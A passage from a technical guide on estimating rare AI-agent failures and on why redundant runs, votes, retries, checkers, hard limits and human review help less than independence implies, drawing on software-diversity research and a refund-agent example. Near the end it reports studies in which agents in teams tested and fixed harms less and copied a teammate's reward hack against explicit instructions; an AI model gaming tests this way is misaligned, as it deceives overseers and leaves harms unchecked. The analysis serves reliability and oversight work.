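All of these methods need a grader that can detect the failure. Some need more access to the model than others, which matters to a team that can only send requests to someone else's model.

| Method | Access to the model | How it can miss an unforeseen failure |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting between prompts (Eshra and colleagues) | Answers only | The failure appears suddenly, without milder stages, or needs prompts that the generator never produces |
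| Splitting within an answer (Liu and colleagues) | Ability to continue partial answers, plus activations for the best results | Answers that lead to the failure look ordinary early on, so few survive |
| Splitting activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Weights | The activations behind the failure are outside the assumed range |
| Reweighting a steered model (Angell and colleagues) | Weights | The steered model rarely fails in this way |
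| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities from two versions of the model | The training that separates the versions did not affect this failure |
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Token probabilities, or many answers to each request | The test omits the requests that trigger it |

If testers discover a kind of failure that their definition left out, they may be able to reuse the answers they already sampled. Liu and colleagues tried this by lowering the toxicity score at which a story counted as a failure. Direct sampling gave a failure probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ under the new threshold. The reused samples from most versions of their splitting method gave almost the same estimate, while two methods that target the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low.

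The rate of rare failures is harder to estimate for agents. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions and note that longer conversations would also require a model of how users respond.

### Checking an estimate by direct counting

Testers can check a method on a milder or more common version of the failure. In the earlier example, about one reply in 1,000 is longer than 1,200 words. In 20,000 ordinary runs, testers should see about 20 such replies, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.06% to 0.15%. If splitting gives an estimate of 0.02% for these replies, testers have no reason to trust its estimate for 20,000 words. They should repeat the method several times, because one estimate may be close by luck.

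Testers can check ALE on an earlier version of the model that still fails often enough to count directly. They should also read the failures from both the ordinary and the amplified runs. If the ordinary runs contain a kind of failure that the amplified runs lack, the reweighted estimate is probably too low. A large gap between ALE's two estimates is another warning. People also need to check a sample of the grader's verdicts, because a direct count that uses the same grader will repeat the grader's mistakes.

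Ordinary tests can also rule out some high estimates. For example, if 10,000 runs produce no failures, an estimated failure rate of 0.1% is almost certainly too high.

A method that passes these checks can still fail at lower probabilities. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, the 2024 activation method overestimated more as the targets became rarer, so a check on the more common targets would have understated its error on the rarer ones. Checking at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 can show whether the error is growing, but an estimate at 1 in 1,000,000 still depends on the method's assumptions.

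## Why redundant copies fail on the same inputs

Engineers protect equipment against breakdowns by adding spare components, and the same idea seems to offer a cheap way to make an AI system more reliable. Suppose the refund shop runs its agent three times on every request and follows the majority. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of the three fail is

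3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 0.001, this is about three in a million. The shop would go from ten wrong payments a day to about one a month.

The real agent would do much worse than this, because it fails only on two-currency requests. If one run pays the wrong amount, the request must involve two currencies, so each of the other runs has a one in ten chance of failing too, rather than one in 1,000. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when two or more redundant components fail on the same input.

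Simple copying gives even less protection in conventional software. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that identical copies contain identical design faults, so an input that triggers a fault makes all of them fail. Giving each copy a slightly different input helps with some faults. In one experiment the paper cites, retries with slightly altered inputs failed again between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault.

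A more ambitious defence is N-version programming, which Butler and Finelli considered. It takes a vote among programs written by people working independently, in the hope that the programs will also fail independently.

### How uneven difficulty causes shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope is usually false. They imagined all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of those programs that fail on it. If two programs come from this population at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². With q(x) for the share of inputs of kind x in real use, the overall chance that both fail is

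Σ q(x) · θ(x)² = μ² + variance of θ

where μ is the average of θ, or the failure probability of a typical single version. The equation follows from the definition of variance, which is the average of the squares minus the square of the average.

If two versions failed independently, they would fail together with probability μ², where μ is the average probability that a version fails. The variance in difficulty across inputs adds to this probability, so real versions fail together more often on average unless every input is equally difficult. This can happen even if the programmers don't copy from each other or make the same mistake.

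Eckhardt and Lee compare this with tossing two coins that each come up tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If someone picks the condition at random and then tosses both coins, each comes up tails half the time, but both do so 26% of the time instead of 25%. Neither coin affects the other, but they are more likely to match because the same condition applies to both.

The same equation works for repeated runs of one AI agent, with θ(x) as the chance that a run fails on x. For the refund agent, θ is 0.1 on the 1% of requests that involve two currencies and 0 on the rest. Then μ² is 0.000001 and the variance is 0.000099, so two runs fail together once in 10,000 requests. If the runs failed independently, this would happen once in a million requests. On a two-currency request, a majority vote of three runs fails with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. Over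 all requests, the vote fails 2.8 times in 10,000, which is 3.6 times less often than a single run. With independent failures, it would fail over 300 times less often.

The benefit of voting therefore depends on how concentrated the failures are on particular inputs. Each row of the next table describes an agent that fails 1,000 times per million requests when it runs once per request.

| How the failures are distributed | Two runs both fail, per million | Three-way vote fails, per million | Effect of voting |
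|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of runs on every request | 1 | 3 | 334 times better |
| 1% of runs on a tenth of requests | 10 | 30 | 34 times better |
| 10% of runs on 1% of requests | 100 | 280 | 3.6 times better |
| 50% of runs on 0.2% of requests | 500 | 1,000 | None |
| 80% of runs on 0.125% of requests | 800 | 1,120 | 12% worse |

In the last row, most runs get the difficult requests wrong, so a majority vote is wrong more often than a single run, and adding voters makes this worse. Eckhardt and Lee give an example with a mixture of difficulties in which the failure probability falls until there are seven versions and then rises.

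Moderate differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to make redundancy much less effective than independence implies. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a typical version fails on two in 10,000 inputs, and no input causes more than a tenth of the possible programs to fail. Using five versions would reduce the failure probability about 100-fold, whereas independence implies a reduction of more than 100,000-fold. Bringing the probability below one in a billion would take 17 versions, instead of the five needed under independence. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent the difficulty distributions in these examples because hardly any data on real programs existed.

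In this analysis, a vote counts as a failure whenever a majority of versions are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. If two runs of the refund agent propose different wrong amounts, the shop can at least see that something is wrong, but it still has no majority for the right amount.

### When different methods have different weak spots

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from the same population, so an input that is hard for one is hard for all. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If two development methods, A and B, produce programs that find different inputs difficult, the chance that a version from each fails is

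μ_A · μ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that even with a positive covariance, the Eckhardt and Lee result is the worst case, at least for methods of similar quality.

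Suppose the shop finds a second agent that fails one time in ten on requests involving vouchers, which also make up 1% of the total. If no request involves both vouchers and two currencies, the two agents never fail on the same request. A majority vote between two runs of the first agent and one of the second would then fail only when both runs of the first agent do. That would happen once in 10,000 requests, a tenth as often as a single run fails. If one of the first agent's runs were replaced by a third agent that never failed on the same requests as the other two, the vote would never fail.

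In *Review of Software Design Diversity*, Bishop (1995) describes two programs from an experiment with nuclear reactor protection software. They had faults in similar functions, but one erred only by giving a 1 when the answer was 0, and the other only by giving a 0 when the answer was 1, so they could never both be wrong at the same time. Other pairs of faults in the experiment caused joint failures far more often than expected by chance.

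It is hard to know in advance whether two versions will tend to fail on the same inputs. Two methods that look very different may still have trouble with the same inputs, and Butler and Finelli argued that joint failures between very reliable versions are too rare to measure.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each used the same specification to write a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out mistakes common to many programs.

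Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 output values differed from a heavily tested reference program's. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%.

At least two of the 27 programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 127 such inputs. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, where independence implies fewer than one, and eight failed together on two inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a result about 100 standard deviations from the value expected under independence.

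About half of the faults involved two or more programs, but the same mistake can cause many shared failures or almost none. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, some students overlooked one of the two ways this can happen. The oversight caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, because the surrounding algorithms differed, but whenever the second program failed, the first did too. Four other programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail for this reason.

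Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities, so the separation between them didn't help. The students also gave similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had caused them the most trouble, as one would expect if some inputs are inherently harder than others.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avižienis, who had proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen, and several of his former students criticized the study. They argued that it used "classroom programmers" on a small problem, imposed no proper development method and tested the programs too little. They also objected that it counted any wrong majority as a failure, even if the wrong outputs differed. They said their own experiment at UCLA had produced different results, with very few identical faults.

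Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after their first paper. Their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% for the programs in an earlier UCLA experiment, though the UCLA test cases may have been harder. The students had tested their programs themselves before the 200 acceptance tests, and the million inputs simulated actual use rather than further testing. Voting separately on each output value, as the critics suggested, gave the same results.

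Knight and Leveson found no sign that anyone at UCLA, where the results had been different, had tested whether the programs failed independently. The UCLA researchers had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make programs fail on the same input. Later research led by Eckhardt at NASA, which involved one of the critics, did test for independence and also rejected it.

The reply makes a convincing case that the programs did not fail independently. It does not establish how strong the dependence would be in other software, and Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result might not extend to other programs. They also never claimed that voting was useless. On average, a three-way vote among their programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of roughly 18, although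 independence would have cut it by a factor of over 600.

The launch problem may have been unusually bad for voting. Bishop points out that its specification often combines conditions with "or". If a program gets one condition wrong, the error has no effect as long as another condition is true. Errors in two programs therefore tend to cause failures on the same inputs, those where all the other conditions are false, even if the errors are unrelated. He estimates that this could make joint failures 10 to 100 times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently.

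But dependence also appeared in problems with little scope for this effect. In the NASA experiment, 20 teams wrote programs to process measurements of an aircraft's motion, and Bishop reports that three-way voting reduced the average failure rate by a factor of only four compared with a single program. (Figures that Knight and Leveson cited before the experiment's publication imply a factor of about 30.) Many of the shared faults came from misunderstandings of the specification. Two quite different faults also caused joint failures because both affected the function that detects broken sensors and tended to cause trouble when a sensor's status changed.

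A later flight-control experiment, with better specifications and more testing, did better. Its average three-way vote was about 13 times as reliable as a single program. Bishop attributes this mainly to better programs with fewer common faults. If a share s of all versions is free of faults, the chance that at least two of three random versions are fault-free is

s²(3 − 2s)

When the probability s that a single version is fault-free is 0.5, the probability of a fault-free majority is also 0.5. At s = 0.9, the probability of a fault-free majority is 0.97. Redundancy therefore gives the most assurance when each version is already likely to be fault-free.

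### The same experiment with coding agents

Cost was another obstacle to N-version programming, since a company had to pay several programming teams. Coding agents can now write extra versions cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 69 combinations of agent program, model and programming language. They used the original specification, 200 acceptance tests and a million random inputs. Forty-eight of the 69 versions passed the acceptance tests.

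| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Most failures by one version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which at least two versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | About 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a single version | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a three-way vote | About 40 | 131 |

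The agents' versions were better individually, but three-way votes among them failed more often than votes among the students' programs. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different random inputs and reference programs. It still fits the theory, since the agents' failures overlapped far more completely. In 121 of the 210 pairs among the 21 versions that ever failed, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

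Most of this overlap came from one mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but this isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points are almost in a line, for example, the circle through them can be enormous, even though a circle just wide enough to span the two outermost points would contain all three. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and with several different agent programs.

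Ron and colleagues nevertheless call their results the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three versions, 11,844 had no failures when the versions voted. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three.

Both figures overstate the benefit of voting. Of the 11,844 perfect groups, 10,296 contained at least two versions that never failed, so the third could not affect the result. In the other 7,000 groups, at least two versions had failures, and voting masked all of them in only 1,548 groups, or 22%. A single version picked at random would have a 56% chance of having no failures, compared with 68% for a random group of three.

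Much of the fall in the average came from a single bad version, which accounted for more than half of all individual failures. The other 47 versions failed 173 times on average, not far above the average of 131 for groups of three. If failures had been independent, the average group would have failed only about 0.3 times in a million inputs.

For this problem, voting was better at protecting against a very bad version than at removing the shared mistake. The worst single version failed on 10,469 inputs, while no group of three failed on more than 419. That protection is useful when a developer can't tell in advance which version is very bad.

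### Which kind of diversity helps most

Testing one specification can't show whether varying the model, the programming language or the prompt does most to keep programs from failing on the same inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared all three in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They asked 12 models to solve 224 competition problems in five programming languages, using three kinds of prompt: a plain one, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one asking for an unconventional solution. They generated five programs per problem for each combination and discarded those that failed any of three basic tests.

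They then formed groups of three and five programs and measured the gain from voting as a share of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. For example, if voting would raise a group's success rate from 80% to 90% with independent failures but actually raises it to 84%, the share is 40%.

| What the programs in a group share | Groups of three | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
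| Different models | 44% | 44% |
| Same programming language | 37% | 37% |
| Different programming languages | 44% | 44% |
| Same kind of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| Different kinds of prompt | 44% | 44% |

Using different models made the largest difference, changing the language made a smaller one, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. In groups of three, all 12 models achieved more of the possible gain when combined with other models than with more samples of their own. But even mixed groups achieved less than half of it, and going from three programs to five barely helped. Overall, voting among five programs raised the success rate only from 88% to 91%.

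The choice of models matters as well as their number. Groups of five drawn from GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, achieved 69% of the possible gain. For one pair of weak models, Ministral 3 and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder, voting in groups of five made the results worse. The most accurate pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, succeeded 97% of the time when voting, but GPT-OSS alone succeeded 98% of the time, and no combination beat that.

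Programs also failed together more often on extreme inputs, such as those of the maximum permitted size. On extreme inputs, 72% of program pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain, compared with 66% on ordinary inputs. Voting among programs is therefore likely to help least on unusual inputs, where a developer might most want protection.

Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 of the faulty programs to find out why they failed. In one problem, which asks whether values on a grid are connected, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most shared the same underlying fault, relying on totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignoring how the values were arranged. Different patterns of failure can still be useful for voting, because a vote needs only a correct majority on each input, but they are weak evidence that the models reasoned differently.

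The study is a limited guide to current systems because it didn't include the largest available models, and the researchers chose problems of middling difficulty, where many programs pass some tests and fail others. Its baseline for independence also assumes that all tests within a problem are equally hard, so differences in difficulty count as dependence. That is appropriate for judging a vote, because Eckhardt and Lee showed that such differences reduce the benefit of voting, whatever their cause.

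### Shared errors outside programming

Models also make the same mistakes when they answer questions in words. Manrique and colleagues tested models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have agreed only a third of the time.

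A majority vote among all 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was correct on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote is still wrong when most of the others agree on a wrong answer.

Shared errors are only part of the reason the vote lost to the best model. The vote also counted weak and strong models equally. It still beat 11 of the 15 models and scored well above their average of about 75%. But if models with the same accuracies had made independent errors, a majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions, even with the weak models included.

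Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. The groups reflected ability more than manufacturer, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus and Gemini may still make different mistakes, because agreement includes correct answers. Given their accuracies, the two must both have been right on at least 77% of the questions. To find models that complement each other, a developer needs to compare them on the questions they get wrong.

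Some of the shared errors came from the questions. Two of the ten hardest asked about a government resolution that the models hadn't been given, a third depended on a court ruling too recent for their training data, and a fourth had an answer option that gave one percentage in words and a different one in figures. Similarly, if the refund agent's instructions don't specify which day's exchange rate to use, different models may all choose the wrong day.

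## Choosing between retries, votes, checkers and human review

Repeated runs tend to fail on the same inputs, so more runs help only if they suit the way an agent fails. The refund shop could allow retries after a rejected attempt, take a vote among several runs, add a checker, set a fixed limit on payments or send some requests to people. Each design has a cost and leaves some failures, and the shop can estimate both in advance.

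### Retries

A system that retries needs a way to recognise success. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, and a checker accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. Each attempt produces an accepted right answer with probability 0.7 and an accepted wrong answer with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The answer the checker finally accepts is therefore right with probability 0.7 / 0.73, or 95.9%, however many retries it takes.

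Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for any number of attempts. If r is the chance that an attempt is right and a is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, then with up to N attempts and a checker that never rejects a right answer,

chance of a right answer = r / (r + a(1 − r)) × (1 − (1 − r − a(1 − r))^N)

The fraction is the ceiling, and the rest of the formula is the probability that the checker accepts an output within N attempts. In the example, three attempts are enough to reach 94.0%. The agent needs only 1.4 attempts on average, so retrying adds little work.

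But retries let more wrong answers through. With a single attempt, 3% of requests get a wrong answer and 27% get no answer. With unlimited retries, every request gets an answer, and 4.1% of the answers are wrong.

Retries have a lower accuracy ceiling when errors repeat on the same inputs. Suppose the agent is right 95% of the time on half of its requests and 45% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 70%, but unlimited retries reach only 94.3%. Later attempts are mostly on the hard requests, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 4.1% on the first attempt to 9.4% on the second. If the agent always fails on the same requests, retries only give the checker more chances to accept a wrong answer.

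Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested retries on programming problems. They used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the checker and a larger set of hidden tests to find which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they retried.

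The share of wrong programs also rose with the number of attempts. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing was free. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same rise for maths answers that human experts rechecked, and finds that model judges underestimated it. A request that needs several attempts is therefore a good candidate for human review.

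### Votes at every step

Voting needs no separate checker, but it works only if errors vary between runs. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). A short conventional program can solve the puzzle, but they wanted to know whether a language model could carry out such a long procedure without a mistake.

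Their system, MAKER, uses a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. The model sees only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. MAKER collects answers until one has k more votes than any other. If each answer is right with probability r, and all wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the chance of choosing the right move is

1 / (1 + ((1 − r) / r)^k)

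The table shows the effect for a model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of completing the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

MAKER used a lead of three votes and made no errors. When errors are rare, reaching that lead takes little more than three answers per move. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per move. Voting on long sequences of moves rather than single moves would take far more answers, because two long answers rarely match exactly.

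The method required steps that the researchers had defined in advance, a strategy that they supplied, and answers that a program could compare exactly. Each step also had to be small enough that the right answer was more likely than any wrong one.

Errors also had to differ between runs. When the model attempted the same 10,000 random moves twice, it got none of them wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, some moves had unusually high error rates. Badly formatted answers and answers longer than 750 tokens often came from confused reasoning, so the researchers discarded them, which removed some of the repeated errors. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

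The refund agent's errors also vary between runs. With a lead of three, it would get about one two-currency request in 730 wrong, or roughly one wrong payment a week instead of ten a day. The shop would need at least 30,000 runs a day instead of 10,000, unless it knew to vote only on two-currency requests. Like a simple majority vote, though, this method lowers accuracy where a wrong answer is the most likely one. If an agent is right 40% of the time on one kind of request and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the vote is right only 23% of the time.

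### Checkers

If an agent fails with probability p, and a checker stops a share c of its failures, the probability that a failure gets through is

p × (1 − c)

A checker as accurate as the shop's grader, which catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct cases, would reduce wrong payments from ten a day to one, but it would also block about 100 correct payments a day. The agent could retry the blocked payments, or clerks could handle them.

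The shop must measure the catch rate on the agent's real failures. Suppose it runs the agent again as a checker and blocks a payment if the two amounts differ. Every wrong payment involves two currencies, and the agent is right on only 90% of those requests. If its errors always produce the same wrong amount, the checker catches 90% of wrong payments, not the 99.9% that the shop might expect from the agent's accuracy on all requests. If the agent got every two-currency request wrong in the same way, the checker would catch none.

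Artificial errors may be easier for a checker to catch than real ones, as they can be for graders, but real failures are scarce. If a checker catches all of 20 real failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its catch rate is at least 86%.

A checker designed differently from the system it checks may miss different errors, but only tests of the two together can show how different. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* (2000) that research has found no simple upper limit on the correlation between two components' failures. In one of their examples, the components are known to fail once in 1,000 and once in 2,000 requests, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on the same request once in two million.

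They then suppose that in a test of 10,000 requests, one component fails ten times, the other fails five times, and the two never fail together. Starting from a uniform prior, they calculate a 95% chance that joint failures occur in fewer than 1.8 of every 10,000 requests. Without the records of the separate failures, the limit would be 2.9. Even with those records, the limit is hundreds of times higher than the rate claimed by assuming independence.

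Adding more checkers may not help. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on answers to two sets of questions. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and hardly changed the final results. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change raised the share of requests with a correct final answer by 1.2 percentage points with four attempts and by 4.8 points with 64.

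Iyengar recommends choosing the number of attempts and checks from a small trial with known answers. Choices made this way came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible result in every setting. Each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short of it in at least one setting.

The shop would need a new trial whenever it changed the agent's model. In Iyengar's analysis, a benchmark's ordinary tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that stronger models have fewer wrong programs among those accepted. The two findings are compatible because stronger models make far fewer mistakes, though the ones they make are harder to detect.

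### A backup simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analyse a design that largely avoids the problem of shared difficulty. It backs up a complex component, which probably contains faults, with one so simple that it may contain none. They call the backup "possibly perfect", meaning it may never suffer the critical failure however long it runs. The Sizewell B reactor similarly backs up about 100,000 lines of protection software with a much simpler hardware system.

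Let pA be the probability that the complex component fails on a request, and pB the probability that the backup is imperfect. The whole system fails only if both components fail, which can't happen if the backup is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect backup fails whenever the complex component does. Whether the backup is perfect doesn't depend on the request, so a difficult request can't make its imperfection more likely. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

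probability of system failure ≤ pA × pB

If the complex component fails once in 1,000 requests and there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect, multiplying the two gives an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the probability that both fail on a request. This simple multiplication doesn't work if both components have faults.

Assessors may still doubt both components for the same reason, such as a misunderstanding of the safety requirements. Littlewood and Rushby add a term for this and suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value, which would double the bound in the example. Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* applies the same approach to software that must meet deadlines. The backup performs only the critical tasks, so engineers can analyse its timing formally.

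For the refund agent, the backup could be a few lines of ordinary code that block any refund above £500. Suppose the agent wrongly proposes such a refund once in 10,000 requests, and the engineers estimate a 1% chance that the code is faulty. Ignoring shared causes, the chance that a request leads to a wrong payment above £500 is then at most one in a million. This figure averages over the engineers' uncertainty about the code. There is a 99% chance that the limit always works and a 1% chance that it lets through up to one large wrong payment a day.

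The limit would mainly reduce the size of each loss. Most of the ten daily errors might remain, because it would not stop the agent from paying £60 instead of £50. A rule against refunding more than the customer paid would stop more errors, but if it read the currency from the same incorrect record as the agent, both could fail together. Either rule must run where the agent can't change it.

Even a backup that works perfectly can do harm if the rule it enforces is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A300 flight in 1997 on which a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor, working exactly as its designers intended, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

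### Handing requests to people

Human review costs much more per request than an automatic check, so the shop has to choose which requests to send to people. One common method is to send those on which the agent's confidence is below a threshold. A higher threshold leaves fewer errors but reduces coverage, the share of requests that the agent handles alone.

Suppose that a low threshold flags 60% of the refund agent's wrong payments and 5% of its correct ones, while a high threshold flags 90% of the wrong payments and 30% of the correct ones. In the table, we assume that the reviewers make no mistakes.

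| Requests sent to people | Reviews a day | Coverage | Wrong payments left a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 10 |
| A random 1% | 100 | 99% | 9.9 |
| Confidence below the low threshold | 506 | 94.9% | 4 |
| Confidence below the high threshold | 3,006 | 69.9% | 1 |
| All two-currency requests | 100 | 99% | 0 |

Sending all two-currency requests to human reviewers is clearly best, but testers have to find the failure pattern first. Until they do, the shop can use the agent's confidence to choose which requests to send for review, although for most agents in the Princeton study, confidence was little better than chance at identifying failures on customer-service tasks.

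Reviewers also miss errors, especially rare ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in pictures resembling baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewing refund requests differs from searching pictures, but the people who reviewed the coffee-ordering agent's conversations also missed many defects, even though defects were common.

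If clerks checked all 10,000 of the agent's payments and missed 30% of the errors, three wrong payments a day would remain. They might miss more than 30%, because only 0.1% of the payments they checked would be wrong. Clerks have more reason to stay alert when checking two-currency requests, where one proposed payment in ten is wrong. Having them work out each amount before seeing the agent's answer would be safer still. The shop can measure their catch rate by adding some deliberately wrong proposals to the queue.

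### Keeping components apart

Agents that work together can also become less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. No solution could meet the targets for both cases caught and treatment cost, so the agents had to balance the two.

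With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agents' did. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was only about one point. Team members tested the finished software less often than single agents, discovered harm less often and were less likely to fix it when they found it. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap, but they explained much less of the gap in a second task, building a news recommender.

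Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to focus on safety. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and give the team a written safety specification. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

Agents can also copy each other's cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted.

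Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. A model reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats in the team's shared record also cheated. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

Copying like this can cancel the benefit of a vote. If three agents worked separately and each had a 7% chance of cheating on any problem, a majority would cheat about 1.4% of the time. If two of them first saw the third's work with its "accepted" label, a majority would cheat about 7% of the time, the same rate as a single agent.

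Voters should not see each other's answers before they vote. A checker should see the request and the proposed payment, but not the agent's arguments for it. A retry should normally start without the rejected attempt, although the agent then can't learn from it. When Vaid's agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, and 32% among agents that had not seen a cheat. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop agents from copying them.

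### Matching the design to the failures

| How the agent fails | Suitable design | What remains | Main cost | When it lets failures through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasionally, and a check can recognise success | Retries | Wrong answers that the check accepts | Extra runs after each rejection | The agent repeats an error until the check accepts it |
| Differently from run to run, with answers that a program can compare | Voting, at every step if the task is long | Steps on which a wrong answer wins | Several runs of every request or step | The most likely answer is wrong |
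| In ways that are easier to detect than to avoid | A checker with different blind spots | p × (1 − catch rate) | A check on every request, plus false alarms | The checker makes the same mistake as the agent |
| Rarely but severely, by breaking a simple rule | A hard-coded limit | At most pA × pB for that rule, plus shared causes | Careful verification and some blocked legitimate requests | The rule doesn't cover the harm |
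| On a kind of request that testers can describe | Human handling of all such requests | Failures on other requests and human mistakes | Staff time for the whole group | Customers send a new kind of difficult request |
| On scattered requests, but with low confidence | Human review below a confidence threshold | Confident errors and those that reviewers miss | Many reviews for each error found | The agent is confident when it is wrong |
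| On the same requests every time, with no sign of trouble | More testing to find the pattern, then a repair or human handling | Patterns that testers haven't found | Testing and development time | The failures are too rare for the tests to reveal |

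## Running an acceptance test

Once the refund shop has chosen a design, it needs a rule for deciding whether to release it. If the testers choose that rule after seeing the results, they can dismiss an awkward failure as untypical or stop after a lucky stretch. In an acceptance test, they therefore write down the following before the first run:

1. **Version:** the exact model, instructions, tools and settings, with any checkers and payment limits that customers' requests will also pass through.
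2. **Limit:** which outcomes count as failures, and the highest acceptable failure probability.
3. **Confidence:** how small a chance a system at the limit should have of passing. For 99% confidence, it is 1%.
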